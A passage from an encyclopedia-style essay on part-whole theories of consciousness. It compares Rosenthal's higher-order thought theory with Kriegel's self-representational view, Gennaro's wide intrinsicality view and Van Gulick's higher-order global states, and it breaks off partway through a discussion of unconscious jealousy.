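# Part-whole accounts of how a mental state can represent itself

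## Why it is hard to explain how a state represents itself

Part-whole theories of consciousness are philosophical accounts of what makes a mental state, such as a perception, a pain or a thought, conscious. They start from the widely supported idea that a conscious state is one its subject is aware of being in. Part-whole theorists add that this awareness is part of the conscious state, rather than a separate state, and that it represents another part of the same state. Philosophers began to develop these views in the mid-1990s, largely in reaction to David Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory, and their appeal is hard to see without knowing what Rosenthal proposed and where critics thought it failed.

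### From awareness to representation

A woman at a kerb watches a red bus go past. There is something it is like for her to see it, in the phrase that Thomas Nagel made standard in 1974. The man next to her has blindsight. Damage to his primary visual cortex has left him, as far as he can tell, blind in one region of his visual field. The bus passes through that region, and he reports seeing nothing, but his visual system may well have registered it. People with blindsight do remarkably well when experimenters ask them to guess what is in the blind region. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, they can tell whether it contains an X or an O, or whether a grating there is horizontal or vertical, and they can reach out and grasp objects in it with something like 80 per cent or more of normal accuracy.

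Both people, then, seem to have a first-order state, meaning a mental state about the world or the body, but only hers is conscious. One natural explanation is that she is aware of seeing the bus and he is not. Philosophers call the general claim the transitivity principle: a mental state is conscious only if its subject is, in some suitable way, aware of being in it. Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, defend it by imagining a person who claims to be in pain but wholly unaware of it. Nobody would count that pain as conscious. A person can be aware of a thing without being in any conscious state, so the principle need not be circular, even though "aware" and "conscious" are near-synonyms. In subliminal perception, for example, a stimulus affects what a person does, so the person has in some sense picked it up without consciously experiencing it.

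From this starting point William Lycan built a short argument in 2001, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* gives in five steps:

1. If a mental state is conscious, its subject is aware of being in it.
2. This awareness is about the state, much as a thought can be about a house: it has the state as its object.
3. Nothing in the mind can be about an object without representing it.
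4. So a subject who is aware of her mental state has a representation of it.
5. So for every conscious state, the subject has another mental state that represents it.

The word "another" in the last step does not follow from the earlier steps. Steps 1 to 4 establish only that the subject has a representation of her conscious state, not where that representation is. Kriegel (2007), in *The Same-Order Monitoring Theory of Consciousness*, gives a version of the argument that stops at this weaker conclusion. Rosenthal placed the representation in a separate state, whereas part-whole theorists place it inside the conscious state.

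Some philosophers also reject the premises. First-order theorists such as Fred Dretske reject the first, holding that a state is conscious when it makes its subject aware of something, whether or not she is also aware of the state. Lycan himself later gave up the second. In 2014 he and Sauret argued that we become aware of our states through attention, which selects a state without representing it. Part-whole theorists have mostly kept both premises, so their case depends on the argument up to step 4.

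### Higher-order thought theory

A higher-order representation is a representation of a mental state. On Rosenthal's higher-order thought (HOT) theory, which he developed from the 1980s on, the representation that makes a mental state conscious is a thought. The woman's perception of the bus is conscious because she also has a thought that she is seeing a red bus. The vehicle of a representation is the physical or functional state that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. HOT theory has two vehicles, a visual state that represents the bus and a thought that represents the visual state, and either could in principle occur without the other.

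On Rosenthal's view, a thought about one's own mental state makes that state conscious only if it meets three conditions. It must be an actual thought, because a mere disposition to have one does not make a person aware of anything. It must be an assertion, because wondering whether one is angry is not yet awareness of anger. It must also seem to arise directly. A patient who accepts her psychiatrist's word that she wants to kill her boss has a thought about that desire, but the desire may remain unconscious. Rosenthal therefore excludes thoughts that come from conscious inference, but he allows those that come from unconscious inference. If I unconsciously infer from the spring in my step that I am cheerful, my cheerfulness is conscious.

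Accounts of higher-order thought theory differ on whether the first-order state must cause the higher-order thought about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes causation in its definition of the theory, while Kriegel points to passages where Rosenthal says that normally no causal connection holds between the two. A theory that doesn't require causation more easily allows higher-order thoughts about states that don't exist, and those thoughts became the main source of trouble.

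The higher-order thought is usually unconscious itself. If it had to be conscious, it would need a third-order thought about it, which would need a fourth, and so on without end. Rosenthal avoids this regress by holding that an unconscious thought is enough to make the perception conscious. Most people would agree that we have a conscious thought about an experience when we introspect, deliberately turning our attention to it, and that we have no such thought when a state is unconscious. Ordinary conscious seeing falls between these cases, which is another reason to expect it to involve an unconscious thought. This also explains why our awareness of our experiences feels immediate, since we do not notice the thought that supplies it.

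As a result, nobody can check the theory by introspection. In *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, Rosenthal (2026) accepts this, treats higher-order thoughts as theoretical posits, and proposes judging rival theories by their implications.

### Wrong thoughts and missing targets

Anything that represents something can misrepresent it, so if a separate thought makes the woman aware of her visual state, that thought might get the state wrong. Critics have found two ways this could happen.

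A mismatch occurs when a higher-order representation attributes to a first-order state a content that the state lacks. Suppose someone has a visual sensation of red and a thought that she is seeing green. Karen Neander (1998) and Joseph Levine (2001) argued that a higher-order theorist has no principled way to say whether her experience is like seeing red or like seeing green. If it is like seeing red, the thought seems to contribute nothing to the character of the experience, and if it is like seeing green, the sensation contributes nothing.

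Rosenthal takes the second option. *Higher-order theories of consciousness* (Rosenthal and Weisberg 2008) argues that consciousness is a matter of how our mental states appear to us, which the higher-order awareness alone determines. Rosenthal and Weisberg support this with the example of wine tasting. A novice who learns the vocabulary starts to notice differences between tastes she could not tell apart before, so new concepts for her own experiences seem to change what the experiences are like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records an objection that weakens this example. "Oaky" is a concept of something in the wine, so the novice may have learned a better way of tasting wine without learning anything about her own mind.

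Rosenthal has better evidence in change blindness, where a viewer fails to notice a salient change in an object. The viewer can be aware of seeing the old feature while her visual system demonstrably registers the new one, and Rosenthal takes this to show that awareness sometimes misdescribes the state a person is in. That may be right, but if her visual system also keeps a trace of the old feature, her awareness may describe the older state correctly and just miss the newer one, rather than misdescribe either.

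The second, more radical problem is the targetless case, in which a higher-order representation occurs but the state it represents does not exist. Byrne raised this problem in *Some Like It HOT* (1997), and Neander and Levine have also raised it. Suppose a person thinks that she is seeing red but is in no visual state. If the thought determines what her experience is like, then it is like seeing red for her, exactly as in the normal case, so she is having a conscious experience. But it is unclear which of her states is conscious. It cannot be the visual state, because there isn't one, and it cannot be the thought, because she is not aware of having it.

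The first part of Rosenthal's reply is that such cases may actually occur. Some dental patients report pain under the drill although the relevant nerves are dead. Fear, noise and vibration seem to make them think they are in pain, and once this is explained to them, they feel only the vibration. Critics answer that the patients may vividly imagine pain, or that expecting pain may cause a real first-order pain. The target would not be missing in either case, and the dental reports do not settle which interpretation is right.

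A bolder response accepts the odd result. Macbeth is in a reasonable sense aware of a dagger although there is no dagger, and Weisberg and Rosenthal conclude that a person can likewise be in a conscious state that does not exist, provided she represents herself as being in it. More recently, Rosenthal has observed that the theory does not predict such targetless cases, so anyone who dislikes them could stipulate that they never occur. He complains that objectors have not made clear why a theory should exclude them without a stipulation.

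I doubt that a stipulation would help much, for a reason Weisberg and Rosenthal give themselves. They note that even if misrepresentation never happened, one could still ask what accounts for the character of experience when everything goes well. Their answer is the content of the higher-order state alone. If so, the visual state is no part of what makes seeing red the experience it is, even for the woman at the kerb. Some philosophers are willing to accept this, but others took it to suggest that it was a mistake to separate the awareness from its object.

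### A state that represents itself outright

The most direct way to undo the separation is to identify the two. Franz Brentano held in 1874 that every conscious state represents both some aspect of the world and itself. Kriegel later defended a theory in this tradition. According to the *Précis of Subjective consciousness* (2011), a mental state is phenomenally conscious if and only if it represents itself in the right way. A state is phenomenally conscious, in Nagel's sense, if there is something it is like to be in it. Taken literally, the theory means that a single vehicle has two contents, one about the bus and one about the state that represents the bus.

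The view that a conscious state represents itself is consistent with steps 1 to 4 of Lycan's argument, but drops the unsupported claim that the state must be represented by another state. It needs no third state to make the awareness conscious, so it avoids a regress. It also rules out targetless cases, in which the represented state doesn't exist, because a state that represents itself exists whenever the representation does. Mismatch may still be possible, since a state could perhaps represent itself inaccurately.

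A sentence such as "this sentence has five words" can refer to itself, but only because English speakers have conventions for using words like "this". A philosopher who wants to explain how minds represent anything cannot start from such conventions, because minds set them up. Naturalistic theories, which try to explain representation in terms the natural sciences could accept, usually start from causation instead. In the simplest version, a visual state represents red because red things reliably cause states of that type. To represent itself in this way, a state would have to cause itself, and nothing does that. Kriegel regards this as the main problem for literal self-representation, and adds that it is not enough to claim that conscious states just do represent themselves.

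The objection is only as strong as the causal theory behind it. Peter Carruthers, for instance, proposed that a state's content depends partly on what the systems that use it are prepared to infer or do. He therefore argued that a perception of red, once it is available to a system that has the concept of experience, also represents an experience of red. He has since given up that theory of consciousness. Anyone who wants causes to play a part in explaining representation still needs a different structure.

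### Two parts and one whole

Making the awareness a part of the state it represents does not by itself explain how the state represents itself. Kriegel gives the example of being glad that the weather is nice, which includes believing that the weather is nice. It would be strange to say that the gladness causes this belief. In the same way, it is hard to see how a whole experience could cause the awareness that is part of it.

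Part-whole accounts avoid this problem by having one part of the state represent a different part. The whole conscious state is M, its monitoring part is M\*, and the part that M\* monitors is M◊. For the woman at the kerb, M◊ is the visual state that represents the red bus, M\* is her awareness of that visual state, and M is the two together. M◊ can cause M\* just as the bus causes M◊, so nothing has to cause itself. Kriegel considers the worry that parts of a single thing cannot be causally related, and replies with the example of a hard-boiled egg, which is hard because it was boiled. If being hard and being boiled both count as parts of the egg in the relevant sense, one part of a thing can depend causally on another.

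Unlike in literal self-representation, M does not represent itself directly in this arrangement, because M\* represents M◊, which is only a part of M. M represents itself only if representing one of its parts can amount to representing the whole, roughly as a painting of a cabinet's front door can count as a painting of the cabinet. It is disputed whether mental states can represent things indirectly in this way.

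Part-whole accounts also bear an awkward resemblance to the theory they were meant to replace. Rosenthal's theory already had a first-order state and a representation of it, and calling the pair one state might change only the vocabulary. Whether it does depends on what kind of whole M is, which Kriegel explains using a distinction from the theory of parts and wholes. A sum exists whenever its parts exist, however they are related, whereas a complex exists only while its parts stand in a certain relation. A molecule is a complex because it stops existing when the bonds between its atoms break, even if all the atoms survive. The state of Hawaii is also a complex, because it would stop existing if its government dissolved for good, even though the islands would remain.

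If M is a sum, then M exists whenever M◊ and M\* both exist, and these are exactly the cases in which Rosenthal also finds a conscious state with a real target. The two sides would then differ over whether to call the visual state or the pair "conscious". If M is a complex, they can disagree about whether someone is having a conscious experience. She might have both the visual state and the thought about it without the relation that binds them, and Rosenthal would say that her experience is conscious while the part-whole theorist would deny it. The part-whole theorist must therefore say what the relation is. Weisberg and Rosenthal, who call it "glue", do not think anyone has yet done so.

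## Gennaro's wide intrinsicality view, from 1996

Rocco Gennaro proposed one of the earliest part-whole accounts in *A Theory of State Consciousness* (1996), a chapter of a book defending higher-order thought theory. He agrees with Rosenthal that a mental state is conscious because its subject has a thought about it, and that this thought is usually unconscious. Unlike Rosenthal, he counts the thought as part of the conscious state. He calls this the wide intrinsicality view, and in 2022 he was still defending it as a version of higher-order thought theory.

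### Drawing the boundary widely

A property of a thing is intrinsic if it doesn't depend on how the thing relates to anything outside it. When a pianist accompanies a singer, having an accompaniment is extrinsic to the singer's melody, because it depends on the pianist, but intrinsic to the whole performance, which includes them both. So whether a property is intrinsic depends on where we draw the boundary of the thing that has it. Philosophers call drawing this boundary "individuating" the thing, and individuating it widely means including more in it.

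Suppose a gardener smells a rose. She has a first-order state that represents the scent, and a thought about that state, which Gennaro calls a meta-psychological thought. Its content is roughly "I am smelling a rose". If the conscious state is just the first-order state, then being conscious is extrinsic to it, because it depends on a separate thought. In a passage from 1996 that Kriegel quotes, Gennaro suggests that we "might individuate conscious states 'widely'", so that the thought is part of the conscious state. Being conscious is then intrinsic to the state, because it doesn't depend on anything outside the state.

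Gennaro gave a more exact definition in a 2022 journal paper. In this report's notation, M◊ is conscious if and only if its subject has a suitable unconscious thought M\* about M◊, and both M◊ and M\* are proper parts of a complex conscious state M. (A proper part is any part other than the whole itself.) Consciousness still consists in a relation, since M\* must be about M◊, but the relation now holds between two parts of M, so consciousness is intrinsic only to M. The gardener's olfactory state, M◊, still needs something outside itself to be conscious, as it does on Rosenthal's theory.

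In the same paper, Gennaro explains why he does not go further and identify M\* with M◊, as a theory of literal self-representation would. A HOT theorist can say that M◊ is conscious because of an unconscious thought about it. If the thought and the state were identical, this answer would explain nothing, and one could not be conscious while the other was not. Gennaro wants to explain consciousness in terms of something unconscious because he hopes to reduce consciousness to representation and, in the end, to brain activity.

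### Smelling a rose and noticing the smell

While the gardener smells the rose, she attends to the flower and does not notice that she has the thought M\*. In a 2014 thesis, Woolley reports Gennaro's claim that in such cases a person is consciously aware only of the content of M◊. So there is something it is like for the gardener to smell the rose, but nothing it is like for her to think that she is smelling it.

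Now she wonders whether the scent seems sweeter than it did yesterday, and her attention moves from the flower to her own experience. On Gennaro's account, she is introspecting, which means her thought about the smell has become conscious. A conscious thought needs a further thought about it, so she also has an unconscious third-order thought about her thought about the smell. Gennaro distinguishes brief introspection, such as noticing a pain, from the deliberate kind, in which someone reasons about her own mental states for a while.

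The boundaries of her states also change. Gennaro (2015), in *The 'of' of Intentionality and the 'of' of Acquaintance*, holds that the conscious thought in introspection is entirely distinct from the state it is about. He welcomes this separation because it allows for the mistakes people make in introspection, such as thinking they are angry when they are really jealous. In his view, M\* cannot misrepresent M◊ in this way within an ordinary conscious experience.

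Gennaro's account of introspection, on which an unconscious higher-order thought becomes conscious, has an awkward consequence. If that is the same thought that was part of the gardener's experience, it leaves the experience when it becomes conscious, and the experience loses the part that made it conscious. Yet she can obviously go on smelling the rose while she introspects. Gennaro could say that a new unconscious thought replaces the old one, or that the old one stays and a second, conscious thought appears beside it. Both answers are coherent, but both require an extra thought that Rosenthal does not need. On Rosenthal's theory, the thought is outside the experience from the start, so it can become conscious without the experience losing a part.

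### What the parts represent

M\* represents M◊ but not itself, and Gennaro's definition does not require it to represent M. He says that no conscious state, and no part of one, is literally about itself, so his view is compatible with causal theories of representation. He calls conscious states reflexive or self-referential only in a loose sense, as one might say that a company audits itself when its audit department checks its sales department.

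M\* also represents the gardener, since its content includes "I". Gennaro thinks this requires only a minimal self-concept, the ability to distinguish one's own body from other things, and he thinks infants and many animals have at least that. In ordinary experience the "I" is unconscious, along with the rest of M\*. Gennaro finds a similar idea in Jean-Paul Sartre, who wrote that when he runs after a streetcar there is consciousness of the streetcar but no I. Sartre nevertheless thought that every conscious state includes an awareness of itself, which does not treat the state as a separate object. Gennaro takes this awareness to be an unconscious thought inside the state, although he admits that many readers think Sartre rejected unconscious mental states.

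Borner, Frank and Williford objected in 2019 that this isn't self-consciousness. They argued that a self-conscious state must represent itself as itself, whereas M\* represents only M◊. Gennaro replies with the philosopher John Perry's example of a shopper who sees a mess in a supermarket aisle and realises that he is the one making it. Realising that something is about oneself takes sophisticated concepts, so Gennaro assigns it to introspection and denies that the gardener needs it to smell a rose. His reply depends on the further claim that ordinary experience involves no conscious sense of self for a theory to explain, and many of his opponents believe that it does.

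### The advantages Gennaro claims over Rosenthal

Gennaro's main argument for putting M\* inside the conscious state is that consciousness seems intrinsic, not relational like being somebody's cousin or being to the left of something. He adds that his view makes sense of the tradition, going back to Brentano, on which conscious states are in some way directed at themselves.

According to Woolley, Rosenthal responds that consciousness may not be as it seems to us. But Gennaro's argument is weak even if we trust appearances. On his own account M\* is unconscious, so the gardener cannot tell by attending to the smell whether M\* is inside her experience. If anything seems intrinsically conscious to her, it is her smelling of the rose, which is M◊, and consciousness is not intrinsic to M◊ on either theory. It is also too easy to make a property intrinsic by enlarging the thing that has it. Being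 next to a lamp is extrinsic to a table but intrinsic to the table and the lamp taken together. Gennaro's enlargement is interesting only if M is a real unit in a way that the table and the lamp are not.

Gennaro is more convincing when he answers Rosenthal's argument that if consciousness were intrinsic to mental states, it would be simple, unanalysable and impossible to explain. In his 2012 book *The Consciousness Paradox*, Gennaro called this a false dilemma. A state with parts can have an intrinsic property that consists in how the parts are related, just as a watch keeps time because of how its wheels fit together. This reply removes one objection to including the awareness in the conscious state, but it doesn't show that the awareness belongs there.

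Gennaro also thinks that his view deals better with mismatches and targetless cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts whether the view has any substantive benefit over HOT theory, though it reports one benefit Gennaro claims, that his view reflects the interplay between sensory states and the concepts we apply to them.

### Applying concepts to sensations

This idea comes from Immanuel Kant. He distinguished sensibility, which passively receives information from the senses, from understanding, which applies concepts to that information, and he called combining such materials "synthesis". Gennaro (2007) suggests in *Representationalism, peripheral awareness, and the transparency of experience* that conscious states are widespread brain states that combine perceptual input with higher-order conceptual activity directed at it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example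 of a person looking at a blue house. Her senses first produce an unconscious visual state. She then applies the concepts "blue" and "house" to this state in a higher-order thought, which results in a conscious experience of a blue house.

On Gennaro's account, M\* transforms the first-order state, M◊, when the two become parts of a larger whole. This differs from Rosenthal's theory, on which a higher-order thought makes no intrinsic change to the state it represents, as Picciuto (2011) points out in *Addressing Higher-Order Misrepresentation with Quotational Thought*. Because Gennaro holds that every conscious experience requires concepts, he credits infants with an innate stock of them, including the concepts of object, time, cause and self.

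The account also bears on an objection by Alvin Goldman. A thought about a rock does not make the rock conscious, so it is puzzling that a thought about a smell should make the smell conscious. Gennaro answers that rocks are not mental states, and that a theory of consciousness need only explain how mental states become conscious. A critical review of his book *The Consciousness Paradox* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* grants this difference but objects that it leaves the process just as mysterious for mental states.

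The reviewer also asks the harder question of why the concepts must occur in a higher-order thought. Someone who sees a brown tree could apply "brown" and "tree" to the tree itself without having any thought about her own mind. Gennaro responds that it is "not a legitimate question" to ask why the higher-order application makes the experience conscious, because the explanation stops there. This leaves unexplained the step that separates him from a first-order theorist, even if every explanation must stop somewhere. It also weakens the appeal to Kant as an account of how M holds together. Combining a sensation with the concept of a tree may well produce a single state, but Gennaro needs to combine the sensation with an awareness of having it.

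### Whether a conscious state can have an unconscious part

Kriegel finds it implausible that M\* is an unconscious part of a conscious state. He argues that whole mental states are conscious or unconscious, and that it is unclear what it would mean for their parts to be either. If a part could be conscious, that would presumably be because it belonged to a conscious state. But then every part of a conscious state would be conscious, and an unconscious part would be a contradiction.

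Gennaro replies, in the 2012 book Woolley draws on, that his critics commit the fallacy of division. They assume that what is true of a whole must be true of each of its parts, although a heavy car can have light bolts. He adds that nobody should expect to be aware of everything in a conscious state, especially if the state is a large pattern of brain activity. Woolley objects that an unconscious part of a conscious state still needs explaining, even if the argument against it is fallacious.

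Kriegel does not commit the fallacy, since he makes a specific proposal about what it would take for a part to be conscious. Gennaro can instead propose, as his own definition suggests, that a part is conscious when the subject has a suitable thought about it. M◊ meets this condition and M\* does not, so there is no contradiction.

M seems to fail the transitivity principle too, since the gardener would have to be aware of being in M. M\* makes her aware of her olfactory state, but she has no thought about the whole that consists of the olfactory state and M\*. By this standard M◊ is conscious and M is not, even though consciousness was supposed to be intrinsic to M. Gennaro could say that M is conscious only in the derivative sense of having a conscious part. Otherwise he would need something like Kriegel's idea that a person can be aware of a whole by being aware of one of its parts.

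Kriegel avoids unconscious parts by holding that M\* is conscious, though only peripherally, in the way that we are conscious of things at the edge of our visual field. In a 2007 paper, Gennaro accepts peripheral awareness in other cases but denies that people who are focused on the outside world are also peripherally conscious of their own experience. He finds no such awareness when he is watching a film or building a bookcase. He accepts that we have peripheral awareness of the outside world, since he sees the calendar on the wall while he looks at his computer screen. He also accepts that it occurs in introspection, where someone thinking about the death penalty might focus on her sympathy for a victim's family and be dimly aware of her wish that no innocent person should die. Finally, he accepts that a person daydreaming in a lecture can be focused on her own thoughts and still hear the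 lecturer.

Kriegel reports the opposite, and it's hard to see how either could persuade the other. To check whether she was peripherally aware of smelling the rose, the gardener has to turn her attention to the smell. On both views, she then has a conscious thought about her experience, which tells her little about what she was aware of before she checked.

### What makes the two parts one state

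Kriegel's more serious objection is that no psychologically real relation unites M◊ and M\*, so Gennaro's M is a mere sum, held together only by our decision to treat them as one state. Gennaro's early statement that we "might" individuate conscious states widely invites this reading because it suggests that we are free to choose the boundary. If Kriegel is right, Gennaro differs from Rosenthal only in what he calls the conscious state, except in cases where the higher-order state misrepresents its target or has none.

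Gennaro replied in 2007 that his whole is a complex, and Kriegel acknowledges that some passages from 1996 point that way. The 2022 definition explicitly requires M◊ and M\* to be parts of a complex state, but this raises the question of what relation makes the state a complex. Kriegel argues that it cannot be M\*'s representation of M◊. M\* would not be the same thought if it represented something else, so this relation could not lapse while both parts survived. He also suggests that it is not enough for the two states to occur at the same time in the same head.

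Gennaro's papers contain two other candidates. One is what he calls conceptual interconnectedness, on which M exists only if the concepts in M\* suit the content of M◊. This has the same defect as representation. If M◊ represents the scent of a rose and M\* is the thought that one is smelling a rose, they suit each other for as long as they keep those contents, but that does not make them one state.

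The other candidate is feedback in the brain. Signals travel forward from early sensory areas to later ones, and at least as many neurons carry signals back. Gerald Edelman and Giulio Tononi argued that these feedback loops are essential for consciousness. Gennaro suggests that loops between M◊ and M\* may partly overlap, so that the lower and higher levels combine to produce a conscious state.

Feedback is a much better candidate, because a loop is a real process and could fail while activity continued at both ends. Suppose an experimenter could block the returning signals while the gardener kept both her olfactory state and her thought that she was smelling a rose. Gennaro should predict that she would no longer consciously smell the rose, and Rosenthal that she still would. If Gennaro's union of M◊ and M\* consists in feedback, the two theories differ about a matter of fact, and Kriegel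 is wrong to say that only a decision unites the parts.

Adams and Shreve, whose criticism Gennaro quotes in *H.O.T. Theory, Concepts, and Synesthesia*, object that such loops are far below anything a person could access, so a theory that relies on them is no longer a higher-order theory. This seems to confuse a thought's vehicle with its content. A thought is higher-order because it is about a mental state, and the brain activity that carries it may be something nobody can introspect. But their objection does point to a gap in the evidence, because a loop between two brain areas does not show that activity in one represents activity in the other. A first-order theorist could accept everything Edelman and Tononi say about feedback and conclude that it only strengthens or stabilises the sensory state.

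The gap would be smaller if researchers knew where M\* is in the brain. Hakwan Lau and Rosenthal place higher-order thoughts mainly in the prefrontal cortex. Gennaro thinks that ordinary conscious states do not need this region, partly because Rafael Malach and colleagues found little activity there in people absorbed in a film, and partly because conscious experience survives extensive prefrontal damage. He looks instead to areas that help represent the self, including parts of the parietal cortex. He also argues that experiments implicating the prefrontal cortex tend to require introspection. The reviewer of his book disputes this for a study by Lau and Passingham, in which participants reported whether they had seen a diamond or a square, and whether they had seen it or guessed. The reviewer counts both reports as judgements about the stimulus, but the second seems to be partly a judgement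 about one's own mind.

Even if neuroscientists located M\* and found a loop connecting it to M◊, the loop would not be enough to make them one state. Returning connections are so common that they also link areas whose activity nobody would count as a single experience. Gennaro has shown how M could be a complex, but to identify the relation that would make it one, he would have to say what kind of activity in a loop unites two states and how it differs from the activity by which two separate states influence each other.

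## Van Gulick's higher-order global states, from 2001

Robert Van Gulick starts with a single united state, whereas Gennaro starts with a perception and a thought about it and must then find something that unites them. On the account Van Gulick has developed since 2001, an unconscious state becomes conscious when it joins a higher-order global state (HOGS), a much larger state that spans many of the mind's systems. The subject's awareness of the original state consists in the organisation of the HOGS. Van Gulick therefore needs no separate thought about the perception, and his M has no detachable part M\* that does the monitoring.

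### How an unconscious state becomes conscious

A woman is on the phone when the kettle in the next room begins to whistle. She doesn't notice it at first, although her auditory system has registered the sound and she is speaking a little louder because of it. When she does notice it, she can tell which room it is coming from, remembers putting the kettle on, and wonders whether to end the call.

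Rosenthal would say that she has acquired a thought that she is hearing a whistle, and that her auditory state need not have changed. On Van Gulick's account, it has changed a good deal. At first this state, M◊, affected only a few processes, such as the one controlling how loudly she speaks. Now it interacts with memory, planning and speech, and these interactions alter it. The response to a high-pitched sound has become part of an experience of a kettle boiling in her kitchen. Van Gulick calls this process recruitment. Kidd (2009), in *Phenomenal consciousness with infallible self-representation*, quotes his definition, according to which the resulting whole has "a heightened degree of reflexive self-awareness".

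Van Gulick takes his architecture from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars set out in 1988. Baars thought of the mind as a collection of specialised systems that mostly work separately and unconsciously. On his theory, a state becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts its content to all of these systems, so that they can use it for reasoning, memory, speech and action. Van Gulick also borrows from Daniel Dennett, who called consciousness "cerebral celebrity". On Dennett's view, a state is conscious to the extent that it has effects throughout the brain, and it doesn't also have to appear before an inner audience.

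The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes global workspace theory as a first-order theory, meaning that it does not require any awareness of the conscious state. Van Gulick adopts its architecture but thinks that a state integrated in this way already involves awareness of itself. To defend this, he has to show that a mind can be aware of its own states without having thoughts about them.

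### Awareness without a description

A mental state has intentionality if it is about something. The thought that one is hearing a whistle is meta-intentional, because it is about a state that has intentionality. It is also explicit, because it describes that state as hearing. Van Gulick argues that a process can also be meta-intentional implicitly, if it has adapted to what certain states represent without describing those states. According to Picciuto, Van Gulick finds this implicit kind in the processes that underlie some basic forms of learning.

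One of Van Gulick's examples is John Garcia's research on rats. In the 1960s, Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a click whenever they drank. They then made some of the rats ill and gave others electric shocks. Afterwards the rats that had fallen ill avoided only the flavour, while the shocked rats avoided only the light and click.

The rats' learning process evidently links sickness to earlier states that represent tastes, rather than to everything that came before it. This makes sense because food often causes sickness and clicks do not. In Van Gulick's view, the process embodies a practical understanding of what those states are about, although no rat has to think that it has tasted something.

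A sceptic could explain the same result without mentioning content. Taste signals reach the brain along particular nerves, and perhaps the learning process just connects sickness with whatever arrives along them. It would then respond to the vehicle (the nerve signal itself) and not to what the vehicle represents. Van Gulick can reply that evolution favoured this connection because activity in those nerves carries information about food. Every brain process, including explicit thought, has to work on vehicles, so working on vehicles can't prevent a process from being adapted to content.

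This reply is reasonable, but the rat's learning process is still far from the woman's awareness of the whistle. To get from one to the other, Van Gulick needs much more implicit meta-intentionality, integrated across the whole mind. He allows for such differences of degree in *Mirror, mirror* (2006), which argues that consciousness and self-awareness both come in many forms and degrees. But he still has to explain why more implicit meta-intentionality should eventually amount to awareness. A cyclist's reflexes have adapted to gravity and momentum, but however good they get, they do not make her aware of either. In *Same old, same old* (2008), Weisberg argues that implicit representation does not capture what people ordinarily mean by awareness. Picciuto agrees, and adds that it does not help explain consciousness in scientific or philosophical terms either.

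### How the use of a state affects its content

Van Gulick's answer relies on consumer semantics, a theory on which what a state represents depends partly on what its consumers do with it. The name comes from a picture of the mind in which perceptual systems produce representations and systems closer to action consume them, for instance by forming beliefs or making plans. Van Gulick favours a version called teleosemantics, on which what matters is the role that a state has adapted to play.

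Peter Carruthers argues for consumer semantics in *Dispositionalist higher-order thought theory (2)*, a book chapter from 2000. When someone sees a tomato, her perception is reliably correlated with the redness of its surface. It is equally well correlated with a complex pattern in her retina, so correlation alone cannot explain why she sees the tomato's colour and not the state of her own eye. Carruthers's explanation is that she uses the perception to think about the tomato and reach for it.

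There is also some evidence that use can change content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes devices that convert a video camera's output into patterns of touch on a blind person's back or tongue. At first the wearer feels only a gentle tickling. If she controls the camera herself, she begins after a time to perceive objects at a distance, and may report that a ball is coming towards her. Carruthers mentions a similar effect in people who wear lenses that turn the visual field upside down. If they can move around, the world eventually looks the right way up again, and it stays that way when they sit still and think about something else.

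In both cases the stimulation stays the same while the person learns to use it differently, as we would expect from consumer semantics. But many stages of processing come between the skin or the eye and the systems that plan action, and the learning may occur in perception itself. If so, the camera wearer has acquired new perceptual states, and the content of her old ones has not changed.

If consumer semantics is right, though, recruitment can change what the woman's auditory state represents, because it gives that state new consumers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Van Gulick can be read as holding that some of these consumers maintain a model of the subject and of her relation to her surroundings. Once the auditory state contributes to this model, it represents how things sound to her as well as what is happening in the kitchen.

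It isn't entirely clear whether the conscious state is the recruited state M◊ or the global state M. Van Gulick's definition begins with the transformation of an unconscious state into a conscious one, which suggests M◊, but he then attributes the self-awareness to the organisation of the whole, which suggests M. He is clearly a part-whole theorist only if the conscious state is M. If it is M◊, the conscious state is one component that gains a second content from its place in a larger system, which is very close to a theory Carruthers was defending at about the same time.

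### Carruthers's dual-content theory

Human beings have what psychologists call a mind-reading system, which attributes mental states to ourselves and other people. Carruthers proposed that a perception becomes conscious when it is available to this system. A perception of red then has two equally fine-grained contents, red, which concerns the world, and *seems red*, which concerns the experience. He explains in *Conscious experience versus conscious thought* that this second content is why conscious experiences present both themselves and the world to us.

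The mind-reading system only has to be able to produce a thought about the perception, so the brain does not have to form a separate thought about every detail of a complicated scene. This is an advantage over Rosenthal's theory if experience is as rich as it seems.

Carruthers supports the idea with a claim about child development. A child might have a mental symbol that she uses when she notices that Anna sees a dog. At two, she can infer from it that Anna is in visual contact with the dog. By four, she can also infer that the dog may look to Anna different from how it really is. Carruthers thinks the symbol's content has become richer because the child can now infer more from it. Alternatively, the symbol may have kept the same meaning while the child learned more about seeing. Carruthers replies that developmental psychologists distinguish children's concepts by the inferences they support,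 but this practice may reflect psychologists' convenience more than what fixes a symbol's content.

Of the inferences a person might draw from a state, Carruthers counts only the immediate ones as contributing to its content. If remote inferences counted too, a person who saw a strawberry and went on to infer that strawberries ripen in July would have a perception with the content *ripens in July*. "It is cold and wet" has a conjunctive content partly because anyone who understands it can immediately infer that it is wet, but she need not be able to derive its more complicated logical consequences.

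This restriction makes sense, but it is awkward for Van Gulick, who emphasises how widely a conscious state's influence spreads. If only immediate uses determine content, a state must reach the right consumers to represent itself, and having effects all over the mind isn't enough. Carruthers names one such consumer, the mind-reading system, and accepts that a creature must have some understanding of experience before its perceptions gain their second content. Van Gulick's implicit meta-intentionality requires much less, so he can credit infants and rats with at least the beginnings of self-awareness, but he is vaguer than Carruthers about which uses of a state matter.

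Carruthers gave up this theory for a first-order one because he had come to think that one could explain the difference between conscious and unconscious states without higher-order representation. Van Gulick has kept the higher-order element, so he needs to show that it contributes something that widespread influence alone does not.

### Unconscious jealousy

Weisberg tests Van Gulick's view with the case of a man who is jealous without knowing it. Kidd quotes the case at length. The jealousy makes the man rude and affects his moods, his other emotions, how he perceives and judges the person he is jealous of, and even his temperature, heartbeat and breathing. His behaviour then affects how the jealousy develops. Many systems are actively using the state, and they seem to have adapted to what it is about. The jealousy therefore appears to meet both of Van Gulick's conditions, global integration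 and implicit self-awareness, yet it is unconscious.

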